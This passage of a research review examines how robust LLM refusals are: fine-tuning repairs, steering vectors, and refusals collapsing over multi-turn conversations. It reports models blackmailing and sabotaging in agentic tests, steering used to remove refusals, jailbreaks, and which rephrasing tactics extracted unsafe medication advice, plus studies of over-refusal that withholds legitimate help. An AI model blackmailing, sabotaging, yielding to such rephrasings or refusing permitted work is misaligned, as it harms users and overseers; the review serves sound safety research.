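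*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) adds support from models whose refusals were weakened in a different way, by fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Fine-tuning on 50 safety examples was enough to restore the refusals. Making each answer begin with an apology also made harmful answers much rarer, without further training. The researchers conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests and had only lost the link between recognising them and refusing.

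The recovery after so few examples is good evidence for that conclusion. I would find the apology less convincing on its own, because text that opens with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to decline something. A model that had never learned to recognise harm might also decline after those words.

The experiment on GPT-4.1 fits the same pattern but is weaker evidence about single examples, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten, which is the number Zhang and colleagues used. Harmful answers rose from 0.0% before the damage to 96.4% after it, then fell back to 0.0% after the repair. This shows that a small repair can work on a large commercial model.

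A clearer test would start with a model trained to be helpful but not yet trained to refuse. If one example made that model refuse broadly too, the example would be teaching it to refuse rather than restoring refusals it had learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test, so their study doesn't show how much a single refusal would change a model without earlier safety training.

### When training stays narrow

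Kutasov and colleagues had much less success with far more data. They trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in scenarios that closely resembled their tool-based tests of blackmail, sabotage and false accusations, but the average rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

The content of the answers mattered more than the choice the model made. The researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it generated new answers, such as to be open about its reasoning and respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on the best set cut misconduct to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this kind of data cut it to about 1%.

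However, the separate audits showed that these gains stayed narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like these, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the more controlled experiments.

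Training on ethical advice generalised further. In this dataset, a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant helps them think it through. The assistant has no tools and faces no threat of shutdown. Even so, 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the blackmail and sabotage tests as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated those tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit.

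The change of setting was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full method. The researchers think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, but they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

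More varied training prompts also helped. The researchers took harmful requests from ordinary chat training and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions. The requests themselves stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. Even so, misconduct in the tool-based tests fell faster when the model trained on these prompts than when it trained on the original chats.

In these tests, a model has to carry out a job without doing something unethical along the way, so none of them measures refusal in the narrow sense. They are still relevant to a worry that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, still had at the end of 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.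 That is a broad judgement about training a character, and refusal of openly harmful requests may well generalise more easily.

### What would reconcile the results?

The results may differ because the audits that exposed Claude's narrow training used tests further from the training examples. Zhang and colleagues changed the topic of the request and sometimes added a trigger, but the model still had to give a short refusal to a request with no earlier conversation. The audits changed the whole situation. If Zhang and colleagues had also tested stories or later turns, they might have found similar limits. Developers might then need something broader than one example, such as training on whole conversations.

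Training on 10,000 good examples barely helped Claude even on similar scenarios, so distance can't be the full explanation. Earlier training probably matters too. Llama, Mistral and Qwen had already learned to refuse requests like those in the test, while Claude had received almost no harmlessness training with tools, so new examples had less to restore. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training leaves such a gap, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the persona it had been trained to adopt.

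The behaviours also differ in difficulty. A model can refuse a request for malware with the same sentence it uses for fraud. In the blackmail scenario, it has to notice the problem, compare several options and find an acceptable one. This could explain why explicit reasoning helped Claude so much, even though the repair example for Llama contained hardly any. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one trick for getting round refusals.

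Later work at Anthropic, however, found that training aimed at a specific failure sometimes does generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods for ten kinds of failure, one at a time. The failures included deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents' best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark they had not trained for, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

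The agents' methods may have generalised because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three benchmarks for privacy violations, and a method that fits the format of one is unlikely to score well on all three. In contrast, the scenarios that Kutasov and colleagues first used all had much the same structure, so a model could do well on them by learning that structure.

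The best explanation of these studies is that one example can restore a broad behaviour the model already had, while a new behaviour needs more varied examples and perhaps reasons as well. Rodríguez and colleagues found that an undamaged Llama-3.1-8B refused far fewer harmful requests with tools than in chat. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, so if their example only restores its earlier behaviour, the repaired model should comply with harmful requests as readily as the undamaged one when it has tools.

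## Does steering hold on new prompts and in later turns?

A steering vector has to push the activations far enough in the right direction each time the model writes an answer. Researchers have measured how well it does this on new prompts, for refusal and for other traits. There is much less evidence about later turns, and nearly all of it concerns behaviour other than refusal.

### Changing the instructions around a question

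To compare steering vectors, Tan and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed the trait they wanted. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the higher the score, the more probable the token. The model's leaning towards the wanted answer $y^+$ over the other answer $y^-$ is therefore

$$m=\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-)$$

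They measured $m$ while adding the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the averages. A steep upward slope means the vector works well, and a downward slope means it has the opposite of the intended effect.

They then added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or in the user's message, and applied a vector they had extracted without that instruction or with a conflicting one. Vectors that worked well in their original setting mostly worked well in the new one too, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama-2-7B and 0.694 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Rank correlation only compares the order of the vectors, so it doesn't show whether they became weaker overall. On average they did, particularly in Qwen.

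Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. If the same holds for refusal, a vector found on cold requests that the model refuses may work least well in framings where the model complies, which is where a developer would need it most. This is an extrapolation, because the study tested multiple-choice traits, not refusal.

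Steering also depended on whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the two labels in the training data. In some datasets the vector worked much better when the wanted answer was B, and in others when it was A.

### Why some vectors are more reliable

A steering vector is usually an average of differences between activations, and an average can hide disagreement. Cosine similarity measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way, whatever their lengths:

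$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and one pair of training texts gave the difference (3, 4). If a second pair gives (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the average, (3.5, 3.5), points nearly the same way as both. If the second pair gives (−4, −3) instead, the similarity is −0.96 and the average shrinks to (−0.5, 0.5). That average has a similarity of only 0.14 with either difference, so steering with it would push activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to both.

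Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama-2-7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets. They compared the activation difference from each training example with the resulting steering vector. Steering had a larger effect, and moved the model away from the wanted answer on fewer questions, in datasets where these differences agreed more closely with the vector. Overall, steering moved the model away from the wanted answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed well-separated groups along the vector.

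These checks are useful because researchers can make them before steering. They are harder to apply to the refusal direction because it comes from separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts with no natural pairs, though researchers can still measure how well the two sets separate. Braun and colleagues did not test refusal. The refusal direction works on new prompts, which suggests that refusal is one of the more coherent behaviours, but this is inferred from steering results and not from measured agreement.

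They also extracted vectors for the same trait from seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well. So two vectors can point in very different directions and still have similar effects on behaviour, much as Joad and colleagues found with their 11 refusal directions.

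The number of training examples matters too. With 5 to 30, vectors for the same trait varied so much between samples that the researchers couldn't compare prompt types. With 200 to 500, repeated samples gave almost identical vectors. This is a reason to distrust vectors averaged over a handful of prompts, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a vector that Mack and Turner's search finds on one prompt, because that search doesn't average differences.

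Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the unreliability to steering adding the same vector everywhere, while the model may represent the behaviour in a more complicated way. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since agreement and reliability could both depend on something else, such as how clearly a dataset's questions express the trait.

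### What else does steering change?

A vector can work on new prompts and still do damage elsewhere. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only what it was meant to change. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide it into three kinds and test them on steering meant to reduce over-refusal:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive, such as fluent writing and school maths.
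- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives when the prompts look different from the training examples.

For each one they subtract the original model's score from the steered model's, so a negative number is a loss. To test robustness, they put each of 25 jailbreaks from a public collection in front of each of 100 harmful requests. Jailbreaks are texts people write to get round a model's refusals.

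Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four open models. They adapted the methods to preserve real refusals, mostly by including refused harmful requests in the training examples. The table gives safety scores from 0 to 1. The scores are based on a classifier that detects harmful content in the answers, so they track refusal closely but not exactly.

| Model | Ordinary harmful requests, unsteered | Change under steering | With jailbreaks, unsteered | Change under steering |
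|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

On ordinary harmful requests, steering mostly left safety intact, although some methods lowered the Llama models' safety by 7 to 10 points. With jailbreaks, every method made every model less safe. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised compliance with harmless requests that look harmful from 84% to between 88% and 94%, while safety under jailbreaks fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. A developer who checked only ordinary harmful requests could easily have judged most of these vectors safe.

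Without steering, jailbreaks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 42 points, which is a failure of its trained refusals to generalise. Steering lowered the score by up to 30 more points.

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay much closer to harmless requests than undisguised harmful requests did. As a hypothetical example, a model might refuse whenever its activations score above 10 along some direction, with undisguised harmful requests scoring around 15 and disguised ones around 11. A push of −2 would lower the undisguised requests to 13, where the model still refuses, and the disguised ones to 9, where it doesn't. The real activations are surely less tidy, but this would explain why the same vector looks harmless in one test and harmful in the other.

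One of the five methods is designed to avoid this problem by removing from the over-refusal vector any part that lies along the direction for refusing truly harmful requests. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B still lost 25 points under jailbreaks, perhaps because that direction was derived only from undisguised requests. Goyal and Daumé warn that the obvious remedy, adding jailbreaks to the training or tuning data, may not work on new jailbreaks. Their test used only 25 jailbreaks, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the loss could well differ with other jailbreaks or models.

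### Steering a model that reasons first

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect how well steering works. To measure the effect on refusal, Yang and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then steered the model against it on 100 held-out harmful requests. Before steering, the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, had refused all 100.

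| Reasoning before the answer | Is the answer steered? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39–43% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Steering failed on more than half of the requests when the original reasoning was left in place. Deleting that reasoning made steering much more effective, so the reasoning had contributed to the refusals. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it complied almost every time.

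The last row is the most relevant to conversations. When Yang and colleagues switched the steering off and kept only the reasoning the model had written under it, the model still complied with 48 of the 100 requests. An intervention can therefore continue to affect a model through text written while it was active, as may have happened in Mack's long conversations with a steered model.

With 100 requests, the gap between 43% and 70% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 39% and 43%, the results for two versions of the direction, is small enough that it could be. The result comes from one fairly small model and doesn't show which part of the reasoning matters. In the examples the researchers read, the original reasoning stressed ethical objections and the steered reasoning left them out, but they did not test deleting only the objections.

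### Ten requests in one conversation

The clearest measurement of steering over several turns concerns style and subject matter, not refusal. In *DIAL* (2026), researchers at the National University of Singapore and elsewhere steered Gemma-2-9B towards concepts such as Shakespeare. Their method, also called DIAL, lets a user set how strongly the model should follow an instruction. It learns from a mixture of two sets of next-token probabilities, one from the model without the instruction and one from the model with it:

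$$\pi_\alpha\propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the same as ordinary prompting, and at $\alpha=2$ the instruction counts for more than it would in a prompt. A small added network, the adapter, then learns to produce similar answers by editing the activations. For each token it picks a direction $u$ of length one and a threshold $\tau$, and changes the activations $h$ to

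$$h'=h+\max(0,\ \tau-u\cdot h)\,u$$

before adjusting their overall size. If the activations already lie far enough along $u$, nothing happens. In this it resembles activation capping, which also intervenes only past a limit, and differs from a fixed steering vector, which pushes equally hard every time.

For each concept, the researchers joined ten requests into one conversation and had two judge models score how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. They compared DIAL with an instruction in the first message.

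| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Instruction in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

An unsteered model scored 0.16, so the instruction had almost no effect by turn 10. This comparison may be a little unfair to prompting, because a model could reasonably apply an instruction in the first message only to its first answer. When the researchers repeated the instruction in every message, prompting still scored 1.27 at turn 10, and prompting combined with DIAL scored 1.62.

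Steering also weakened in later turns, even though it acted on every token. To check whether the later requests suited the concepts less well, the researchers also sent each request alone. Over turns 2 to 10, the steered answers scored 0.65 lower than answers to the same requests sent alone, so the earlier turns probably caused the drop.

DIAL was trained only on single requests, so its thresholds may not have suited activations that reflected a long conversation. The researchers therefore trained a new version with one to four unrelated earlier turns placed before half of the training requests. Its overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, while the original's had fallen to 0.75 by the end. Training the new version took about three times as much computing, but the added context probably explains the improvement, because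 extra passes over the original data had brought no consistent gain on single requests. Kutasov and colleagues got a similar benefit from adding unneeded tools to training prompts.

Refusal may not fade at the same rate as a concept like Shakespeare, which has to be worked into every answer, whereas a refusal takes only a sentence. *DIAL* did not run the standard tests with harmful requests, and its one result about refusal comes from single prompts. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, refused to play an evil character when the prompt asked it to, and scored 0 out of 100 for that persona. Steering towards the character raised the score to 24.4 when the prompt did not mention the character, but only to 0.4 when it did. The prompt seems to have triggered a refusal that steering could not overcome.

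### When the user pushes back

Nobody argued with the model in *DIAL*'s conversations. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studied steering when a user does. The researchers steered three models towards one of two competing values, such as self-direction or security, while another model played a user who favoured the same value or the opposite one. Each conversation lasted ten turns. They scored the answers for each value with a probe, a simple formula trained to detect values from a model's activations, and took the difference between the two scores.

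Some strong first-turn effects mostly disappeared by the second turn. In one set of conversations, a system prompt told the model to favour self-direction while the user pressed for security. Qwen3-14B scored 2.10 for self-direction over security on the first turn, then between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Llama-3.1-70B declined gradually from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no such decline. These figures come from steering by system prompt, so they aren't direct evidence about steering vectors.

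The drop in Qwen's score also overstates how much the steering decayed. The opening message was the same in every condition and drew a strong response even from the unsteered model. With the same user pressing for security but no system prompt, Qwen's score still fell by 1.18 over the conversation, compared with 1.96 with the prompt, so more than half of the decline would probably have happened without the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B's unsteered score barely moved, so its decline does seem to reflect the system prompt's effect fading.

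The effects of steering vectors held their direction better, but the vectors often made the model's answers incoherent. A judge model rated coherence on a scale up to 100. When Liscio and colleagues used a vector to steer Qwen towards security, with a user who also wanted security, the answers turned into repetitive loops and scored 25.0, against 83.5 for the unsteered model. Steering the same model towards self-direction gave a score of 87.7. The researchers were already using the smallest strength with a clear effect, so reducing it would not have solved the problem. A version that adjusted its strength to the current activations delayed the breakdown but did not prevent it.

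When the steered model and the user favoured opposing values, the one the model favoured without steering prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. If refusal behaves similarly, a vector that removes it from a well-trained model might wear off as the conversation goes on, while one that strengthens it might last. The researchers didn't test this. The probe measures values, and they didn't check its scores for these conversations against human judgements.

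### A refusal signal after one harmless turn

Only one of the multi-turn results here concerns refusal, and it measures a signal inside the model and not the model's answers. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, wanted models to follow a refusal with an explanation or a safer suggestion. To avoid disturbing harmless conversations, their method first checks whether the model already leans towards refusing. It computes the cosine similarity between the activations and a refusal vector at each of the $L$ layers, and takes the average:

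$$s=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(h^{(l)},\,v^{(l)}\big)$$

If $s$ is above zero, the gate turns on steering. The refusal vector is the difference between harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. Because both groups are harmful, the vector is less likely to pick up the mere presence of a harmful topic.

The gate opened for 93.0% of 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B when each request came alone, and for 89.5% when each came after a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. The rate fell from 94% to 88% in one set of 100 requests and from 92% to 91% in the other.

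This suggests that one friendly exchange has little effect on the internal signal. Kwon and colleagues report no refusal rates for the two-turn conversations, so we can't tell whether the model kept refusing. Rodríguez and colleagues found, in tests with tools, that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Kwon and colleagues also call their two-turn setting minimal. In *DIAL*'s conversations, about half of the total drop in scores came at the second turn, but the scores kept falling after it.

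In the single-turn tests, gated steering made Llama far more likely to offer an alternative, but it didn't increase refusals. On AdvBench, the model refused 93.5% of requests without steering and 92.3% with it. Across all the harmful requests, the share of answers offering an alternative that contained harmful information rose from about 2% to about 13%, which is a failure of control specificity in Goyal and Daumé's sense.

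The gate turns steering on only when the model already tends towards refusing. If that tendency disappeared over a longer conversation, the gate would keep steering off just when the model was most likely to comply.

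## Does a model that refuses the first message refuse the later ones?

A model that refuses the first message often doesn't refuse later ones, even when nobody has tampered with it. In Kwon and colleagues' test, asking one harmless question beforehand barely changed the internal refusal signal. Answers are much less stable when the user rephrases a request the model has already refused.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight unmodified models in 4,000 short medical conversations. When the first answer was safe, the model still gave unsafe medication advice in one of the next two answers 61.4% of the time.

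### Three messages about one illness

Each of the 500 scripts in the study has three user messages. In the first, the user describes a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with a swollen face, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for help with medication. In the next two, the user seeks help with the same plan in different words, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe. The user never drops the plan or mentions getting medical care.

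A language model drafted the scripts, and two physicians reviewed all of them. Every model received the same user messages regardless of its answers, so all models faced an equally persuasive user, but each model saw its own earlier answers.

A judge model, GPT-4o, read each conversation up to the answer in question and chose one of three labels:

- SAFE: the answer refuses, explains the risk, sends the user to a professional, or otherwise gives nothing that would advance the plan.
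- LEAKY: the answer mentions medication relevant to the case, but doesn't recommend or confirm a treatment, give a dose, offer a usable substitute or help the user obtain anything.
- UNSAFE: the answer does at least one of those things, even if it also contains a warning.

With $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ as the labels of the three answers, the collapse rate is

$$\frac{\text{conversations with } Y_1=\text{SAFE and } (Y_2=\text{UNSAFE or } Y_3=\text{UNSAFE})}{\text{conversations with } Y_1=\text{SAFE}}$$

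Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, gave a SAFE first answer in 398 conversations but an UNSAFE answer later in 193 of them, a collapse rate of 48.5%.

| Model | UNSAFE, 1st answer | UNSAFE, 2nd answer | UNSAFE, 3rd answer | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 48.5% |
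| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| All | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 61.4% |

Most changes from SAFE to UNSAFE happened at the second message. Of the 2,915 conversations with a SAFE first answer, 1,565 turned UNSAFE at the second message and 224 more at the third. When a model had given two SAFE answers, its third was UNSAFE 12% of the time. The conversations that got this far may be the ones where the model was firmest to begin with, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that refusing twice makes a model firmer.

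Some models also went back to refusing. After a SAFE first answer and an UNSAFE second one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to SAFE in 91 of 145 conversations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 38 of 328. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first, listed drugs when the user made the question hypothetical, then refused a third version and pointed out that the user was asking the same thing again.

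To check GPT-4o's labels, two physicians independently labelled 400 of the conversations. They agreed on 92.2% of the answers before settling their differences, and GPT-4o matched their final labels on 94.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.858 between the physicians and 0.895 between GPT-4o and their final labels. GPT-4o was less reliable when it labelled an answer LEAKY, as the physicians gave only about half of those answers the same label. On this sample, the collapse rate was 60.1% using the physicians' labels and 54.7% using GPT-4o's, so the figures in the table are probably a little low.

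The rates for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern. In an earlier run with less uniform settings, GPT-5.4's collapse rate was 17.7 points higher. Jamil and Schmitt used no system prompt and turned reasoning off where they could, so the same models may behave differently in a consumer app.

### Which follow-ups worked

There were seven kinds of follow-up. The table includes only conversations whose first answer was SAFE. In some conversations in the last column, the second answer was already UNSAFE.

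| What the follow-up does | UNSAFE as 2nd message | UNSAFE as 3rd message |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions someone with similar symptoms and the treatment they reportedly got | 79.9% | 52.8% |
| Asks for general education | 75.5% | 48.4% |
| Makes the case hypothetical | 68.6% | 51.9% |
| Asks about another patient | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Asks for an alternative treatment | 39.8% | 42.0% |
| Asks about dose, frequency or duration | 34.3% | 40.3% |
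| Asks what to request at a pharmacy | 21.5% | 19.9% |

The top four move the question away from the user's own treatment, while the bottom three openly ask for practical help. Models were far more likely to keep refusing the open requests, which is what we would expect if refusal depended partly on how a message sounds.

There are also more mundane explanations. A question about dose has little to refer to if the model hasn't named a drug yet, and a model can easily give a safe answer to a pharmacy question by suggesting the user speak to the pharmacist. Jamil and Schmitt also didn't assign the kinds independently of the other features of a script, so they treat the comparison as descriptive.

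Caution about a particular illness didn't last either. When the patient was an infant with a fever, only 9.2% of first answers were UNSAFE, the lowest of the ten groups of illnesses. The collapse rate for those conversations was still 54.3%. The collapse rate was 57.9% for life-threatening cases and 66.1% for cases that were serious but not life-threatening.

The models may have answered the latest message while giving too little weight to what the user said at the start. Jamil and Schmitt consider this consistent with their results but did not test it.

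### Longer conversations and newer models

Jamil and Schmitt collected their answers in July 2026 and stopped after three turns. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) went up to seven turns and included newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model played an AI companion, such as a friend or romantic partner. Another model played the user and tried to bring out one harmful behaviour, for example manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The researchers ran 1,300 set-ups at each of four lengths and counted a conversation as unsafe if the companion showed the behaviour at any point.

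| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of ten models | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

The best of these models rarely fail, but their failure rates still at least double between one turn and seven. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, which could explain part of the rise.

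The first answer was unsafe in only 16.4% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, which implies a collapse rate of roughly 25%. It also implies that about 4.6% of first answers were unsafe across all seven-turn conversations, about half the rate in the one-turn test. The simulated user probably starts more gently when it has more turns to build up. If so, the one-turn test is harder than the opening of a long conversation, and comparing one-turn and seven-turn results understates how much worse the later answers are.

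Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up. Between 85 and 100% of first answers were safe, compared with 38 to 61% of sixth answers and 15 to 44% of 51st answers.

Later in these conversations, the user's messages generally became milder but the answers kept getting worse, according to the classifier that labelled both. A mild message can still pursue a harmful aim, and by this stage the conversation contained many of the model's own unsafe answers. Because the conversations continued after the first unsafe answer, the late figures measure how often a model was still complying, not how often a refusal failed for the first time. Two requests are also too few to generalise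 much to other topics.

A longer conversation doesn't always make a model more permissive. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, recorded thousands of refusals by recent Claude models, nearly all of which cited restrictions on cyber content. Claude Opus 5 refused 72.6% of the tasks that depended on something more than 40 turns back, but 40.7% of the others. The two rates were within 4 points of each other in the later Claude Opus 5.5 and equal in Claude Fable 5.1. The refusals seem to be unnecessary ones set off by a content filter, so they are weak evidence of whether the models would give in to a persistent user.

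### Do the same models come out on top?

If every model weakened by the same amount after the first message, developers could learn which model is safest by testing only first answers. Jamil and Schmitt ranked the eight models by unsafe first answers and again by collapse rate, and the order stayed the same for all but four of the 28 pairs. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than both GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick on first answers but worse on collapse rate.

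Comparing models by collapse rate can be unfair, because each model's rate covers only the conversations it began safely. Llama began only 219 of its 500 conversations safely, probably the ones where refusing was easiest. Counting every conversation with an UNSAFE answer anywhere in it avoids this problem. By that count, three of the four swaps remain, and the one between DeepSeek and Llama disappears.

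The rankings change about as much in the companion conversations, where six of the 45 pairs of models switch order between one turn and seven. Some of those models were within a percentage point of each other at the start, so part of this could be chance. MiniMax-M3's drop in rank is harder to attribute to chance. It had the second-lowest unsafe rate at one turn (2.6%) but the fifth-lowest at seven (18.5%), about twice the rate of the three models that overtook it.

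Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, compared 13 open models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.732. The best model on single messages ranked third on conversations, and the best model on conversations ranked sixth on single messages. But the two tests use different scenarios, so some models' ranks may have changed because of the topics rather than the extra turns.

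Single-message tests therefore seem good enough to tell a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but they are less reliable for choosing between models with similar scores.

### When users explain themselves

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on collapse, but it would serve many users badly, because people often ask for something that sounds worse than it is and then explain.

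Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, built a benchmark called CarryOnBench from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. One user asks how to impersonate a celebrity online, for instance, and turns out to be studying social media marketing. For each request the researchers made a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the real purpose, leaving out anything that could help someone do harm. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the checklist, the share of the user's need that a conversation meets is

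$$U=\frac{|\{c\in\mathcal{C}: \text{some answer in the conversation provides } c\}|}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

The study tested 14 models in conversations of two to six turns. A language model wrote the user's follow-ups, but each conversation followed a fixed plan, such as pushing back first and then explaining. In two thirds of the conversations, the user clarified their purpose at least once.

In their first answers, the models met 10.5 to 37.6% of the need. The share rose to about 25 to 72% when the user stated the purpose in the same message as the request, so the models had been withholding information they could give. After clarification over several turns, the share reached 37.0 to 75.2%. The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the share of conversations in which a judge model found that at least one answer broke usage policies.

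| Model | Need met, first answer | Purpose stated at once | With clarification | Without clarification | Violations, first answer | Violations, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
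| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% | 24.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

In 13 of the 14 models, clarification over several turns met more of the need than stating the purpose at the start. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that accumulated context works better than a full initial explanation. But $U$ counts everything provided in any answer, and several answers can cover more of the need than a single answer. Conversations without clarification are a fairer comparison because they also contain several answers. Compared with those, clarification added about 23 points for GPT-5.4 and 37 for GPT-OSS-120B, so the explanation itself mattered.

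The kind of follow-up made a large difference to how much the model helped. When users explained their purpose without repeating the question, the answers met 16.4 points more of their need than the model's average answer. Repeating the question with the purpose included gained 14.9 points, but added more than twice as much harmfulness as explaining the purpose alone. When users argued or merely reworded the request, the answers met 7.1 points less of their need than average and were no safer.

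A strict first answer didn't keep the rest of the conversation safe. Zheng and colleagues grouped conversations by how much of the need the first answer met: none, up to half of what the model gave when it knew the purpose, or more than half. After clarification, the average harmfulness in all three groups was between 3.0 and 3.3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Violation rates after clarification varied widely between models, from 12.2% to 67.2%. Safer first answers still predicted somewhat safer conversations, partly because a conversation's score is that of its most harmful answer, which may be the first.

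### When is a changed answer a failure?

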